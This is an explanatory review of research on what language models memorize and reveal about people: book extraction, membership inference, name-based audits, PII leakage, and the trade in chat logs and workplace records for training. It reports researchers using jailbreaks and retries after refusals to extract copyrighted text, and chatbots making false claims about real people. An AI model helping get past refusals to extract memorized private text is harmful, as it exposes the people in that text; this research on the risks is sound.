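Closed commercial models refuse some requests and filter some outputs. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether these safeguards prevent extraction by someone who sees only the generated text. In August and September 2025, they tried to recover 13 books from four models. For each book, they supplied a short opening and asked the model to continue. Two models refused until the researchers used a jailbreak, an input designed to bypass refusals.

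The researchers counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order, and divided their total length by the length of the book. These results are for the first *Harry Potter* book. The cost covers generating the text after the opening.

| Model | Share recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost | Jailbreak needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 | Yes |
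| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 | Yes |

The table can't be used to rank the models by how much they had memorized, because the researchers used different settings for each model and usually report the single most successful run. GPT-4.1 took 5,179 jailbreak attempts, against 258 for Claude, and then refused to go past the first chapter. When Ahmed and colleagues started again from the first sentence of each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more. GPT-4.1's low figure therefore partly reflects its refusals, and someone who already had more of the book could get around some of them.

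*Harry Potter* was also unusually easy to recover. Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, even though the researchers had mainly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced at least 94% of four famous books. None of the four models could continue the less famous romance novel *The Duchess War* or a novel published in July 2025, after the models were trained.

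The researchers told the developers in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By then Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface, but the method still worked on some of the other systems. The developers of all four models have since released better ones, but models still memorize text. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI retracted a coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Verified, after finding that leading models could reproduce its reference solutions almost word for word.

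Developers of open-weight models can't withdraw them from use as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. People downloaded Llama 3.1 70B from the hosting site Hugging Face about 105,000 times in May 2025 alone, nearly a year after its release. Meta can't add a filter to those copies, and anyone who has one can apply any extraction method that researchers invent later.

### Can an outsider tell whether a text was in the training data?

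Membership inference requires the suspected text and, in most versions, the probabilities the model gives it. Duan and colleagues tested five such attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, and all five did little better than guessing. Against the largest model, the best attack scored an AUC of 0.56 on a sample from the whole Pile, where 0.5 is chance. Code from GitHub was the main exception, with scores of up to about 0.7.

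Duan and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to training for about one epoch on a very large corpus, which fits the evidence that membership becomes harder to detect as the corpus grows. The other cause is overlap between documents. In Wikipedia articles outside the training set, an average of 32.5% of seven-word sequences also appeared in it, so the model had still trained on some of the same wording.

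The attacks also failed when the researchers changed a few words of a training document. The attacks often classified the altered version as not in the training data, and did so more confidently than for documents that really were not in it. A medical record with one word changed can still reveal the diagnosis, so an attack that looks only for the exact document can miss a leak that matters to the patient.

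Earlier studies had reported much higher AUCs, around 0.8. Many took training texts from before a model's cutoff date and unseen texts from after it. Those two groups differ in the events, names and dates they mention, so a program could separate them quite well without using the model. When Duan and colleagues drew both groups from the same source and period, most of the apparent success disappeared.

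Weak attacks are at most part of the explanation, because even the stronger attack by Hayes and colleagues had only modest success against models trained for a single epoch. That attack relied on 128 extra models, each of which took about as much compute to train as the target, and the whole study used more than 4,000. Doubling the number of extra models to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so adding more would hardly have helped.

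The attack also needs text very similar to the target model's training data, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial model. Hayes and colleagues found that the result for many individual texts could flip if the target model had seen the same data in a different order, so the attack would be poor evidence that a model had trained on one person's record.

Outsiders can more easily detect whether a model was trained on a collection of documents than on a single one. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) found that attacks can work when they pool results from many documents. Suppose an attack has an AUC of 0.55 on one document, and an outsider has 100 documents that were either all in the corpus or all absent. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, averaging them gives an AUC of about 0.90. Pooling could expose the use of a prolific blogger's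 archive or a company's leaked files, but it doesn't help detect the use of a single page that mentions someone.

Fine-tuned models are also easier to attack, because the original model is often public and attackers can compare the two. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that needs no extra training, only token probabilities from the fine-tuned model and a comparison model. It compares the probabilities where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong, since both models tend to give easy tokens high probability.

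### Can a model retain text it saw only once?

*Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* (ICLR 2025) tracks complex sequences that appear only once in training and finds that many of those the model memorizes persist through later training. Some do not look memorized just after the model trains on them but become recoverable later, even though they never appear in training again. Much personal text appears on only one page, so these results give a reason to doubt that dilution and deduplication would protect most of the people on those pages.

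The paper uses the term "latent memorization" for text that a model has memorized but does not reproduce in its ordinary outputs. Small random changes to the finished model's parameters can reveal this text. Only the developer and people with an open-weight copy can make such changes. A developer who finds no leaks in a model's ordinary outputs and publishes the parameters may therefore have missed text that others can recover. The paper also offers a test, based on the model's loss, that developers could use to look for such text before release.

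Other evidence suggests that models rarely memorize much of a sequence they see only once. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment that inserted sequences once into the training of models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. At its peak, the larger model reproduced about 12 tokens of a sequence. That result came from training with batches of 128 sequences, whereas pretraining for these models used batches of 1,024, in which each sequence has less influence. The paper concludes that models smaller than 6.9 billion parameters are extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary sequence from one exposure during pretraining.

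It also finds simpler explanations for many apparent cases. Some sequences had copies that a plain text search missed, and others followed patterns, such as ordered numbers, that the model could continue anyway. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues had similarly noticed that the rare passages their largest model reproduced tended to be easy to complete.

These findings are compatible if models seldom memorize text from one exposure but often keep what they do memorize. Some people would still be at risk, since many phone numbers fit in twelve tokens. Larger models also seem to need fewer exposures, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro has more than 200 times as many parameters as the larger model in the 2024 experiment. Nobody has published a comparable single-exposure test at that scale.

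### What do famous books show about obscure personal text?

The book experiments show that models can store very long passages and that refusals don't reliably prevent people from extracting them. They are a poor guide to how often personal text can be recovered, because *Harry Potter* is copied and quoted all over the web and anyone can look up its first line. An old forum post about someone's divorce may exist in only one place, and a stranger won't know how it begins.

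Obscure books are a closer comparison, and the models reproduced very little of most of them. Repetition elsewhere on the web probably explains much of the difference. Llama, Qwen and Google's Gemma models all reproduced the same two parts of *Beloved*, which contain widely quoted lines, but most of the models reproduced little of the rest. Personal text that many sites copy, such as a leaked message, is probably at higher risk than a page that nobody quotes.

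Even a low memorization rate can amount to a lot of text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. If the lowest figure applied to V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens, the model would have memorized 33 billion tokens, or about 235,000 books' worth. The estimates come from other models and may not apply to V4-Pro, and an outsider could recover only part of the memorized text. The total also doesn't show how much of that text would be about private individuals.

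The book tests also detect only runs of 50 tokens or 100 words, so they would miss a home address or a diagnosis that a model gives in answer to a question.

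## How much do released models reveal about particular people?

When a user asks a model about someone by name, often only that person can reliably check the answer. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) therefore had 303 European Union residents test their own names on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Another 155 EU residents answered a survey about which details would worry them. The researchers also tested eight models, including GPT-4o, on public figures and on invented names.

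The audit covers 50 attributes, from eye colour to criminal convictions. Each participant chose three and entered the true answers. For each attribute, the software sent GPT-4o up to five versions of a sentence with its last word cut short, such as "Harry Potter's residence is Ho", and told it to complete the word. One fragment was the first two letters or digits of the true answer, and 20 others were random. The software ranked the answers mainly by how often each came up, and the participant judged whether the top one was right.

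### Which facts did GPT-4o get right?

Participants judged 45% of the top answers correct, and GPT-4o reached at least 60% accuracy on 11 of the 50 attributes. Five easy attributes (sex or gender, sexual orientation, native language, eye colour and hair colour) made up about a third of the tests but 63% of the correct answers. On all the other attributes combined, GPT-4o was right about a quarter of the time. Two of the 11 results of 60% or more are also based on very few people: awards received (2 of 3 correct) and number of people killed (7 of 8).

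The table compares GPT-4o's results for participants with those for public figures. The results for public figures are average precision, the share of the model's top answers that matched a known fact.

| Attribute | Public figures | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 99% | 94% (101 of 107) |
| Sexual orientation | 88% | 84% (51 of 61) |
| Number of children | 84% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Date of birth | 83% | 4% (2 of 45) |
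| Spouse's name | 75% | 17% (1 of 6) |
| Mother's name | 62% | 10% (1 of 10) |
| Occupation | 61% | 7% (2 of 30) |
| Father's name | 54% | 0% (0 of 8) |

GPT-4o did about equally well for both groups on attributes with only a few likely answers, but far worse for ordinary people on attributes with many possible answers. It got 7 of 24 places of residence right, but none of the 9 medical conditions or 4 phone numbers.

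These samples are small because participants avoided testing the details that worried them most. People in the survey worried most about their phone number, residence and medical conditions, but fewer than 3% of those who used the tool tested their phone number or a medical condition. The method also tended to cut dates and multi-word answers short, which may have lowered some scores. But the 83% for public figures' dates of birth may be too high. The scoring software accepted answers that were only similar to the truth, and the paper also reports a recall of zero for dates of birth, meaning that the software counted none of the true dates as found.

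### How can a model be right without having memorized anything?

If 90 people in a group of 100 are heterosexual, a model that answers "heterosexual" for everyone will be right 90% of the time without having information about any of them. That is better than GPT-4o's 84%. The 90% is the answer's base rate, the share of people for whom it is true. GPT-4o probably got the number of people killed right for seven of eight participants by giving a common answer, since Staufer and Morehouse report that "0" made up about 80% of the models' answers to that question.

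A person's name can make a model's guesses about them more accurate. If 99% of people called Jane are women, a model can get Jane Doe's gender right without having seen any text about her. It can also guess that someone with a Portuguese surname speaks Portuguese. GPT-4o was right 50.3% of the time for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28.4% for those who thought it did not.

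The measure from Morris and colleagues, which counts memorization in bits, shows how much this matters. If a model with only general knowledge would give the right answer with probability *p*, a correct answer can reflect at most this much memorization:

log₂ (1 ÷ *p*)

For Jane's gender, this is about 0.014 bits. A full date of birth has more than 35,000 possible values, so getting one exactly right could reflect about 15 bits, roughly a thousand times as much.

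Staufer and Morehouse tried several ways to separate stored associations from guesses. One was to measure how consistently a model gave the same answer across prompts, which they call confidence. Confidence was high for public figures, lower for invented names, and in between for participants. The participants' scores had two peaks, which suggests that GPT-4o has firm associations with some of their names and not with others. But a model can also repeat a guess consistently. Many models answered "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for phone number with high confidence.

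The researchers also ran each prompt with "Person" in place of the name and subtracted the resulting probabilities, to correct for answers the model would give about anyone. This correction probably had little effect on which answer ranked first, because the ranking formula gives 95% of its weight to how often an answer appears and only 5% to the corrected probability.

Staufer and Morehouse's most interesting evidence is that GPT-4o's accuracy stayed fairly high for people with blue eyes, an uncommon trait. If it were guessing the most common eye colour, it should have done badly for them. Staufer and Morehouse consider this hard to explain by naive guessing, though they can't rule out clues in the names. The prompts may also have helped, because the random fragments always contained at least one vowel, so "bl" and "br" could appear only when they began a participant's own answer. Such hints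 were not always enough, since GPT-4o got handedness right for only 1 of 17 participants even though "ri" should give away "right-handed".

Accuracy was also higher for facts that participants had seen or put online (60.8%, compared with 32.2% for other facts). Memorization would produce this gap, but the two sets of facts differ in other ways. Most participants who tested their gender said it was online, and gender is easy to guess. Occupation was online for 83% of those who tested it, but GPT-4o was nearly always wrong about it.

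*Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a model's output alone cannot show where a correct answer about a person came from. The source may be a memorized record, clues in the prompt, several indirect references in the training data, or what is true of most people.

### How much of the answer is already in the prompt?

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested directly for one source of false evidence, hints in the prompt. They measured how much of the answer the prompt already contains:

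overlap = length of the longest string shared by prompt and answer ÷ length of the answer

Suppose the prompt ends with a fax number, 555-6788, and the answer is the phone number 555-6789. The two numbers have the same first six of seven digits, so the overlap is 0.86. A model that copies the fax number and changes the last digit might get the phone number right without having memorized it.

The researchers tested three multilingual models, with 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters, in 32 languages. All three models had trained on mC4, a public web corpus, so the researchers could look up real names, email addresses and phone numbers in the training data. The table gives the results for the largest model.

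| Prompt | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 tokens before the detail in the training data | 527 (1.08%) | 118 (0.23%) |
| The person's name, sometimes with another contact detail | 172 (0.06%) | 12 (under 0.01%) |
| A general request, such as for a list of phone numbers | 140 (0.29% of those generated) | 2,074 (0.28% of those generated) |

When the prompt was the original text, the overlap averaged 0.90 for the email addresses the model recovered and 0.50 for those it missed. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. When Luo and colleagues counted only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, recovery fell almost to zero in every language. Of the 172 email addresses recovered from names, 143 were Gmail addresses, most of which closely resembled the owner's name. The few phone numbers recovered this way were all Russian, and the digits of each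 also appeared in the person's email address.

The models could also complete contact details that were not in their training data when given strong enough hints. Eight membership inference attacks did little better than chance, with AUC scores between 0.50 and 0.60. Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies substantially overestimated the leakage of personal details.

The results show that many apparent leaks are weak evidence of memorization, but the strict test can also miss real cases. If Jane Doe's address is jane.doe@gmail.com, any prompt that names her will overlap heavily with the address, so the test can't count it even if the model has memorized it. The added harm in that case is small, since a stranger could guess the address without a model.

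The 2,074 phone numbers are harder to dismiss, because the prompts contained no hints about any particular person. Some could be chance matches, since a web corpus contains so many phone numbers. A user also couldn't tell which 0.28% of the generated numbers were real, or whose they were.

Hints don't explain all recall either. *Hubble*'s model could usually pick a much-repeated email address out of a set of similar ones. The largest model Luo and colleagues tested is also small by current standards. When they prompted it with the original text or a name, they counted only its most probable output, which tends to undercount what a model can reproduce.

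### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. In both, models mostly succeeded when the answer was easy to work out from the prompt, and they almost never produced a particular person's phone number. Staufer and Morehouse also supplied hints of the kind that Luo and colleagues try to exclude, such as "Ma" for "male" and "bl" for "blue". Each hint is half of the answer, so a cutoff of 0.5 would exclude both prompts.

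Researchers disagree mainly about what counts as a privacy problem. Luo and colleagues do not treat a detail as evidence of a leak if the model could have worked it out from the prompt. Staufer and Morehouse argue that if a model reliably attaches a claim to someone's name, the claim matters to that person wherever it came from. A developer deciding what to train on needs to know whether the text was memorized, but someone whose employer asks a chatbot about them has more reason to care about the answer than about its source.

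Participants considered only 4% of the outputs privacy violations, perhaps because most had asked about things like hair colour, but 72% of participants wanted to be able to have such information erased or corrected.

Both studies could understate what current models reveal. On public figures, the best models in the audit, Grok-3 and GPT-5, had F1 scores of 0.54 and 0.47. F1 here combines precision with the share of true facts found. Two of the small open-weight models scored below 0.20. Larger models also memorize a text from fewer copies. Staufer and Morehouse tested ordinary people's names only on GPT-4o, and much stronger models have since been released.

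### Can a wrong answer cause harm?

People can lose a job or a friendship over a model's false statement about them, whether or not the model has memorized anything about them. Chatbots have falsely stated that real people committed crimes or had died. After Microsoft's Bing Copilot produced false information about one man, the service was blocked from using his name, which hid the error without correcting it.

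The audit shows how such errors can arise. When asked about people who did not exist, most of the eight models confidently gave default answers such as "male" or "bisexual". Only Ministral 8B spread its answers almost evenly. When asked how many people each participant had killed, GPT-4o answered correctly for seven of eight. If the eighth had killed no one, the wrong answer could have been a false claim of homicide, though the paper does not report what the model answered.

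Staufer and colleagues add that people often share names, and that a model may attach a famous person's details to someone with a similar name. Removing personal text from the corpus would not prevent these errors and could cause more of them, since models seem to fall back on defaults when they have no firm association with a name.

A model can make false claims about a person by extrapolating from true ones. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) gives a model three facts about a user and sorts the model's claims about that user into four groups: stated in the facts, reasonably inferred, based on a stereotype, or fabricated. If one fact is that Anna is a night-shift nurse, then "she works in healthcare" is a reasonable inference, "she is gentle" is a stereotype, and "she has two children" is a fabrication. In one part of the study, the model sorts its own claims, and the paper warns that such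 self-monitoring can mislead.

### Do researchers pay too much attention to recall?

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. By their count, 92% dealt with either memorized training data or cryptographic protection for users' chats. Less than 8% dealt with the three threats they consider more neglected: inferring unstated facts, gathering scattered facts, and leaks through AI agents that handle a user's data. Because the 92% combines two topics, it doesn't show how much of the research is about memorization alone.

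**Inference from writing** doesn't require any record of the person in the training data. Staab and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models can infer sensitive traits from text that seems harmless. For example, an anonymous poster might mention a tram line, a school reunion and a knee operation in separate comments. From these, a model could infer the poster's likely city, age range and health condition. A human reader could often do the same, but a model can do it for thousands of accounts. Staufer and colleagues note that writing style and hints about job or location can also help a model work out which of several people with the same name a text is about.

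**Gathering scattered facts** requires only a model that can search the web. Mireshghallah and Li describe how ChatGPT's deep research feature found the name of someone's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Many websites accept such facts as answers to security questions for resetting passwords. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) studies the same kind of risk by using models to combine the public traces people leave online.

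People can also be harmed without anyone repeating the original fact. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical cancer survivor whose national law allows them not to tell insurers about the illness. The survivor discusses their fear of its return with a chatbot that remembers past conversations. When they later ask the chatbot for help with an insurance form, it drafts answers that mention regular hospital visits and a health-related career break. The insurer's software then rates the survivor as a higher risk, although the form never mentions cancer.

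The best reply to Mireshghallah and Li is that recall is the part of the problem a developer can control by choosing training data. If a developer leaves out a page about someone's divorce, the model can't recite it, but it can still infer a divorce from messages a user pastes in, and a search agent can still find the page if it is online. Someone deciding whether to train on more of the web therefore has good reason to focus on recall, even if other threats harm more people.

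The separation isn't perfect, because models learn from the same web text how names, places and habits go together. But that general knowledge hardly depends on any one person's page. Inference also matters when deciding whether to release a model's weights, because anyone with a copy can profile strangers and no provider can notice or refuse.

### Who is most exposed?

Models recall more about **public figures** than about anyone else. In one audit, the larger commercial models often gave their religion, party membership and sexual orientation with more than 80% precision. Much of this information is already in Wikipedia or its companion database, Wikidata, which the audit used to check the answers, so a model adds little to what a search would find.

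GPT-4o was right 45.6% of the time for **participants who called their name rare** and 50.0% of the time for those who called it common. This is a weak test of whether a rare name makes someone easier to identify, because most of the correct answers were easy to guess for anyone. When the model recalls facts rather than guessing, a rare name should still make the recall more dangerous, since everything stored under that name is probably about the same person. With a common name, the greater risk is that the model mixes up several people.

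Privacy software also protects some names less well than others. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) finds that models can overlook names that could also refer to something else, such as "Paris". A filter that uses such a model to remove names will leave the ones it overlooks in the text.

Models are unlikely to recall details about **people mentioned on only a few pages**, since text that appears only once in the training data usually leaves little trace. These people may be more at risk from false answers, because the model has little information about them. Someone who already knows a lot about them could also extract more than a stranger, as *Hubble*'s biography tests showed.

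The people most exposed to accurate recall are probably private individuals whose details appear on many pages, such as someone whose home address spread during a harassment campaign or a sole trader whose personal phone number appears in dozens of directories. Their details may occur in the training data often enough for a model to memorize them, and unlike most public figures, they may have had no say in how widely those details spread. Neither Staufer and Morehouse nor Luo and colleagues tested this group separately.

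## What private text are developers turning to?

Most of what people write never reaches the public web. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms, such as social networks, hold about 1,000 trillion tokens, and that messaging services hold a similar number. The total is roughly four times the raw text on the indexed web. But they calculate that training on all this private text would delay a shortage of training text by only about a year and a half, and they call doing so a grave violation of privacy.

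The delay is short because demand grows so fast. Adding 2,000 trillion tokens to the 510 trillion on the indexed web gives 4.9 times as much text. If demand grows 2.4 times a year, the extra time is:

log(4.9) ÷ log(2.4) ≈ 1.8 years

This rough check assumes that private messages are as useful as web pages, and no single developer could obtain all of them. Private text therefore can't do much to relieve the shortage that Epoch AI forecasts. Developers are collecting it anyway, mainly from their own users and from companies that sell their internal records.

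### Chats, posts and uploads

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the privacy policies of six American chatbot developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025. All six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. Anthropic was the last to adopt this default. It had trained only on chats from users who explicitly agreed, but moved to an opt-out system in September 2025 (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*).

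The table gives the terms for four of the developers. Anthropic's are from 2026 and the others from King and colleagues.

| Developer | Can users opt out? | How long it keeps chats | Other user data it may train on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training; otherwise 30 days | Coding sessions, data from its browser tool |
| Google | Unclear | 18 months by default; 3 years if a human reviewer has read them | Uploaded files, voice recordings, data from other Google products |
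| Meta | No clear way | No fixed limit | Posts, photos and captions, but not private messages |
| OpenAI | Yes | Indefinitely in some cases | Uploaded files and images |

Google's entry is unclear because King and colleagues' text finds no obvious way to opt out, while their summary table lists one.

Business customers generally get better terms. OpenAI does not train on organizations' data unless they opt in. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) exempts its work, government and education plans from training, along with software that connects directly to its models. These protections do not cover a client's file that an employee pastes into a personal account.

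Opting out also has limits. When a user turns the training setting off, Anthropic stops using their earlier chats for future training. But according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the data stays in training runs already under way and in finished models. Anthropic can also use chats flagged for safety review to train its safety team's models. Raw files from connected services such as Google Drive are exempt, but text a user copies from them into a chat is not.

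Companies widened their collection in 2026. According to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026), Google announced in July that it would train on photos and other material that people upload through Search unless they opt out. In August OpenAI announced Computer History, an optional feature that lets ChatGPT keep a record of the apps and websites a person uses. Companies don't necessarily train on stored histories, but they can change their terms later. Anthropic's 2025 change covered only new and resumed chats.

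A user can at least look for the setting, but the people they write about can't. Someone who asks a chatbot how to support a sister with a particular illness discloses her diagnosis, and she has no account from which to object. Of the six developers, only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers, addresses and similar details from chats before training. King and colleagues point out that the rest of a conversation can still identify someone. They cite a case in which contract workers reviewing chats for Meta routinely saw identifiable information, and journalists identified at least one person from the chats they were shown.

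Chats could supply a lot of text. ChatGPT had 700 million users in August 2025. If each typed an average of 50 words a day, they would produce about 16 trillion tokens a year, half of what DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. The 50 words are a guess, and some users opt out of training. Still, a popular chatbot could plausibly give its developer a stream of new human writing that no competitor can copy.

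### The trade in workplace records

Spirit Airlines, an American low-cost carrier, stopped flying in May 2026. Google won the bankruptcy auction for the airline's internal records with a $10 million bid. The archive includes roughly 100 million emails and 500 million workplace chat messages from Microsoft Teams. The August sale agreement also listed 3.4 million payroll records and 148,000 employee tax forms, according to The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data*. The sale excluded customer profiles.

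Hong (2026), in *‘Adding insult to injury’*, reports Google's assurance that a third party would remove all personal information before Google received the data. The agreement let Google choose and pay that third party. It also required the cleaned data to keep its "referential integrity", meaning that links between records survive. If the cleaning firm replaces Jane Doe's name with "Person 4127", the same label appears on every email, support ticket and payroll record of hers. These links make the archive more useful, but a former colleague who recognises one message could use them to find all the others.

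The flight attendants' union objected to the sale but did not try to stop Google from buying the data altogether. In *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly*, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) argued that the agreement protected consumers' privacy but did not mention employees' privacy. Both are lawyers at EPIC, a privacy organisation that filed a brief supporting the union. The agreement excluded anything that counts as personal data under applicable law. This might have covered some employee records, but their confidentiality remained uncertain.

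Google then accepted stricter terms. It agreed not to take health records, drug and alcohol test results, safety and disciplinary records, or identification documents. It also promised not to re-identify anyone and to let an independent assessor, chosen with the union's help, review the cleaned data. The union withdrew its objection, and a judge approved the sale on November 17 (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*). These exclusions don't cover ordinary emails, so most employees' privacy still depends on how well the cleaning works.

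Smaller companies are selling their records too. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* relays a Forbes report about SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down and sell what they have left. Financial News' *Is My Messenger Chat Training AI?* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Information, whose reporters interviewed about 20 people in the business, including the head of the data broker Protege.

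| Seller | Buyer | Price | Promised protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spirit Airlines | Google | $10 million | De-identification, with an independent review |
| Closing startups, through SimpleClosure | Not disclosed | $10,000 to $100,000 per company, in nearly 100 deals over a year | Removal of PII |
| Various companies, through Protege | Not disclosed | At least $100 million in total in 2026, up from $30 million in 2025 | Removal of PII before AI developers receive the data |
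| Wormly, a startup | Four bidders, all refused | Offers of up to $300,000 | None needed, since no sale took place |

Most of these deals are secret, so outsiders can't check how thoroughly sellers remove personal details. Some buyers may prefer to do this themselves. In the auction of Spirit's archive, Mercor, a company that supplies AI training data, bid $5.2 million, then offered $7 million if it could take the raw records and anonymise them itself. Bids rise during an auction anyway, so the difference doesn't establish what the raw data was worth.

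Individuals can also sell their own data. Axios' *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training* (2026) describes a marketplace where people install a tracker on their phone, choose which activities it records and set a price. Earlier attempts to pay consumers for personal data struggled to attract users. Verb's sellers at least choose to take part, unlike Spirit's employees.

### Is scarcity the reason?

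People in the data trade often attribute these purchases to a shortage of public text. Bobby Samuels, Protege's chief executive, told The Information that AI labs had "already scraped the entire internet", then added that they now want real interaction between people. That is a different motive from a shortage, and Samuels profits if developers believe either claim.

The size and price of Google's purchase from Spirit suggest that developers don't want workplace records mainly for their volume. If an email averages 200 tokens and a Teams message 20, Spirit's messages come to about 30 billion tokens, or 0.1% of V4-Pro's training text. Google paid $10 million, and at the same price per token, a corpus as large as V4-Pro's would cost $11 billion. The comparison is rough, because the $10 million also bought software code and flight records, but no developer would pay anything like that for ordinary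 pretraining text.

The archive's value probably lies in its connected records of work. For example, a ticket reporting a software fault leads to emails about the cause, then a code change, a review and a result. The Next Web argues that scraped web text can't provide such sequences, which developers need to train agents (models that carry out tasks with many steps). Developers also use company records to build simulated workplaces, known as reinforcement learning gyms, where agents practise tasks and receive rewards for success. According to Gizmodo, The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending up to $1 billion on these gyms.

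Chats show developers what people ask for and where a model fails to help. When Anthropic changed its terms, it said users' data would improve future models' coding, analysis and reasoning, as well as its detection of harmful content.

King and colleagues link the collection of user data to the shortage of web text, but a developer can also want kinds of text that the web lacks. The public web never held many complete records of how an office works, so developers would probably want such records even if the web were twice as large. The privacy risks of using private text have already begun, and finding more public text would not necessarily end them.

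### Why a private token may be riskier

Leaking a private message does more harm than reciting a public web page, because the message has usually never been searchable. Private text is also likely to be trained on in ways that favour memorization. Developers tend to use it in fine-tuning or other late stages of training, and *Hubble* showed that models retain more of what they see late. Specialised datasets are also small enough that developers can train on them many times.

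The same detail can recur often within a small archive. Spirit's emails came from 80,000 accounts, or about 1,250 emails per account. If an employee signed 600 of hers with her mobile number, it would appear in the archive's 30 billion tokens at a rate of 20,000 copies per trillion. *Hubble* recovered biographies that had been copied 16 times, a rate of only 160 copies per trillion tokens. If Google mixed the emails into a much larger corpus, the rate for the employee's number would fall proportionally.

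De-identification should also catch most phone numbers in email signatures, but it is more likely to miss a remark about an employee's unusual illness. Such a remark may be written only once, but every reply that quotes the email adds another copy.

### What do fine-tuned models remember?

When developers fine-tune a chatbot, they often train it to predict only the reply, with the user's message as input. Two 2026 studies suggest that this greatly affects what the model memorizes.

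Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, trained models to turn rough drafts into formal emails. They planted examples in which the finished email contained a four-digit code. In some examples the draft also contained the code, while in others the researchers had blanked it out. Models trained on drafts with the code learned to copy it, but failed to recall it later from a draft without it, even after extensive repetition in training. Models trained on drafts without the code had to learn it from the surrounding details, such as the sender's name, and could become reliable at recalling it later.

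This finding means that partly redacting chat logs could be worse than not redacting them at all. If a developer's software removes a phone number from a user's message but misses it in the chatbot's reply, the developer has recreated the riskier version of the experiment.

To detect weak traces of memorization, Schwarzschild and colleagues had the model rank all 10,000 possible codes by probability and calculated:

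exposure = log₂(10,000) − log₂(rank of the true code)

A code ranked first scores 13.3, and one ranked 5,000th scores 1. In one run, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on codes that appeared between 2 and 64 times. Many of the codes that appeared four times could be extracted with greedy decoding, and even those that appeared twice scored well above the baseline. In another run, every planted code appeared only twice, and the scores fell to the baseline. The two runs also differed in the total number of planted examples, so the cause is uncertain, but the risk to one record seems to depend partly on the other records in the training data. A developer who plants a few test secrets and finds no leak may therefore get a different result with real data.

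Codes that appeared a few times very late in training could leave a stronger trace than codes that appeared much more often earlier.

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) examined personal details that appear only in the input. One of the datasets contained 26,306 discharge summaries from a German hospital. The researchers trained models to write the follow-up plan from the rest of each summary, a task that did not require learning anyone's name. Training on their datasets took 10 to 25 epochs. They then tested each model by giving it the 50 tokens before a name and, in the easier version, the name's first letter.

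This table shows how many names the models completed correctly in the easier version, with the number of different names in brackets.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 25 (15) | 91 (15) |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 40 (22) | 57 (25) |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 83 (41) | 48 (29) |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 90 (44) | 70 (36) |

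The models had presumably never seen these private records before fine-tuning, so the names they got right at that stage were probably guesses based on the first letter and the surrounding text. After fine-tuning, the smallest model gave more correct answers, but these covered no more distinct names than before, and the two largest models did worse. Without the first letter, the smallest model got one name right both before and after fine-tuning. This is weak evidence that a model will reveal which patient a record describes.

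A looser test counted any name the model produced that appeared anywhere in the dataset, even if it did not belong in that record. Without the first-letter hint, the 3-billion-parameter model produced 558 different names before fine-tuning and 1,236 after. Some of these are common German names that a model can produce without seeing the dataset, as the score before fine-tuning shows, but the increase suggests that the model had picked up names it did not need for its task. Even a list of names could be a serious leak for a hospital, because it would reveal that the people on it were patients or staff.

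Repetition was a poor predictor of which names came out, explaining less than 24% of the variation in how often the smallest model produced each name. Details in document headers were among the most frequent in the dataset, yet the model memorized them only when the researchers made the learning rate about ten times as high, so that each update moved the parameters further. Szep and colleagues suspect that a model mostly retains details whose context is useful for its task. If they are right, that would help explain why results from pretraining, where the model has to predict every token, don't carry over directly.

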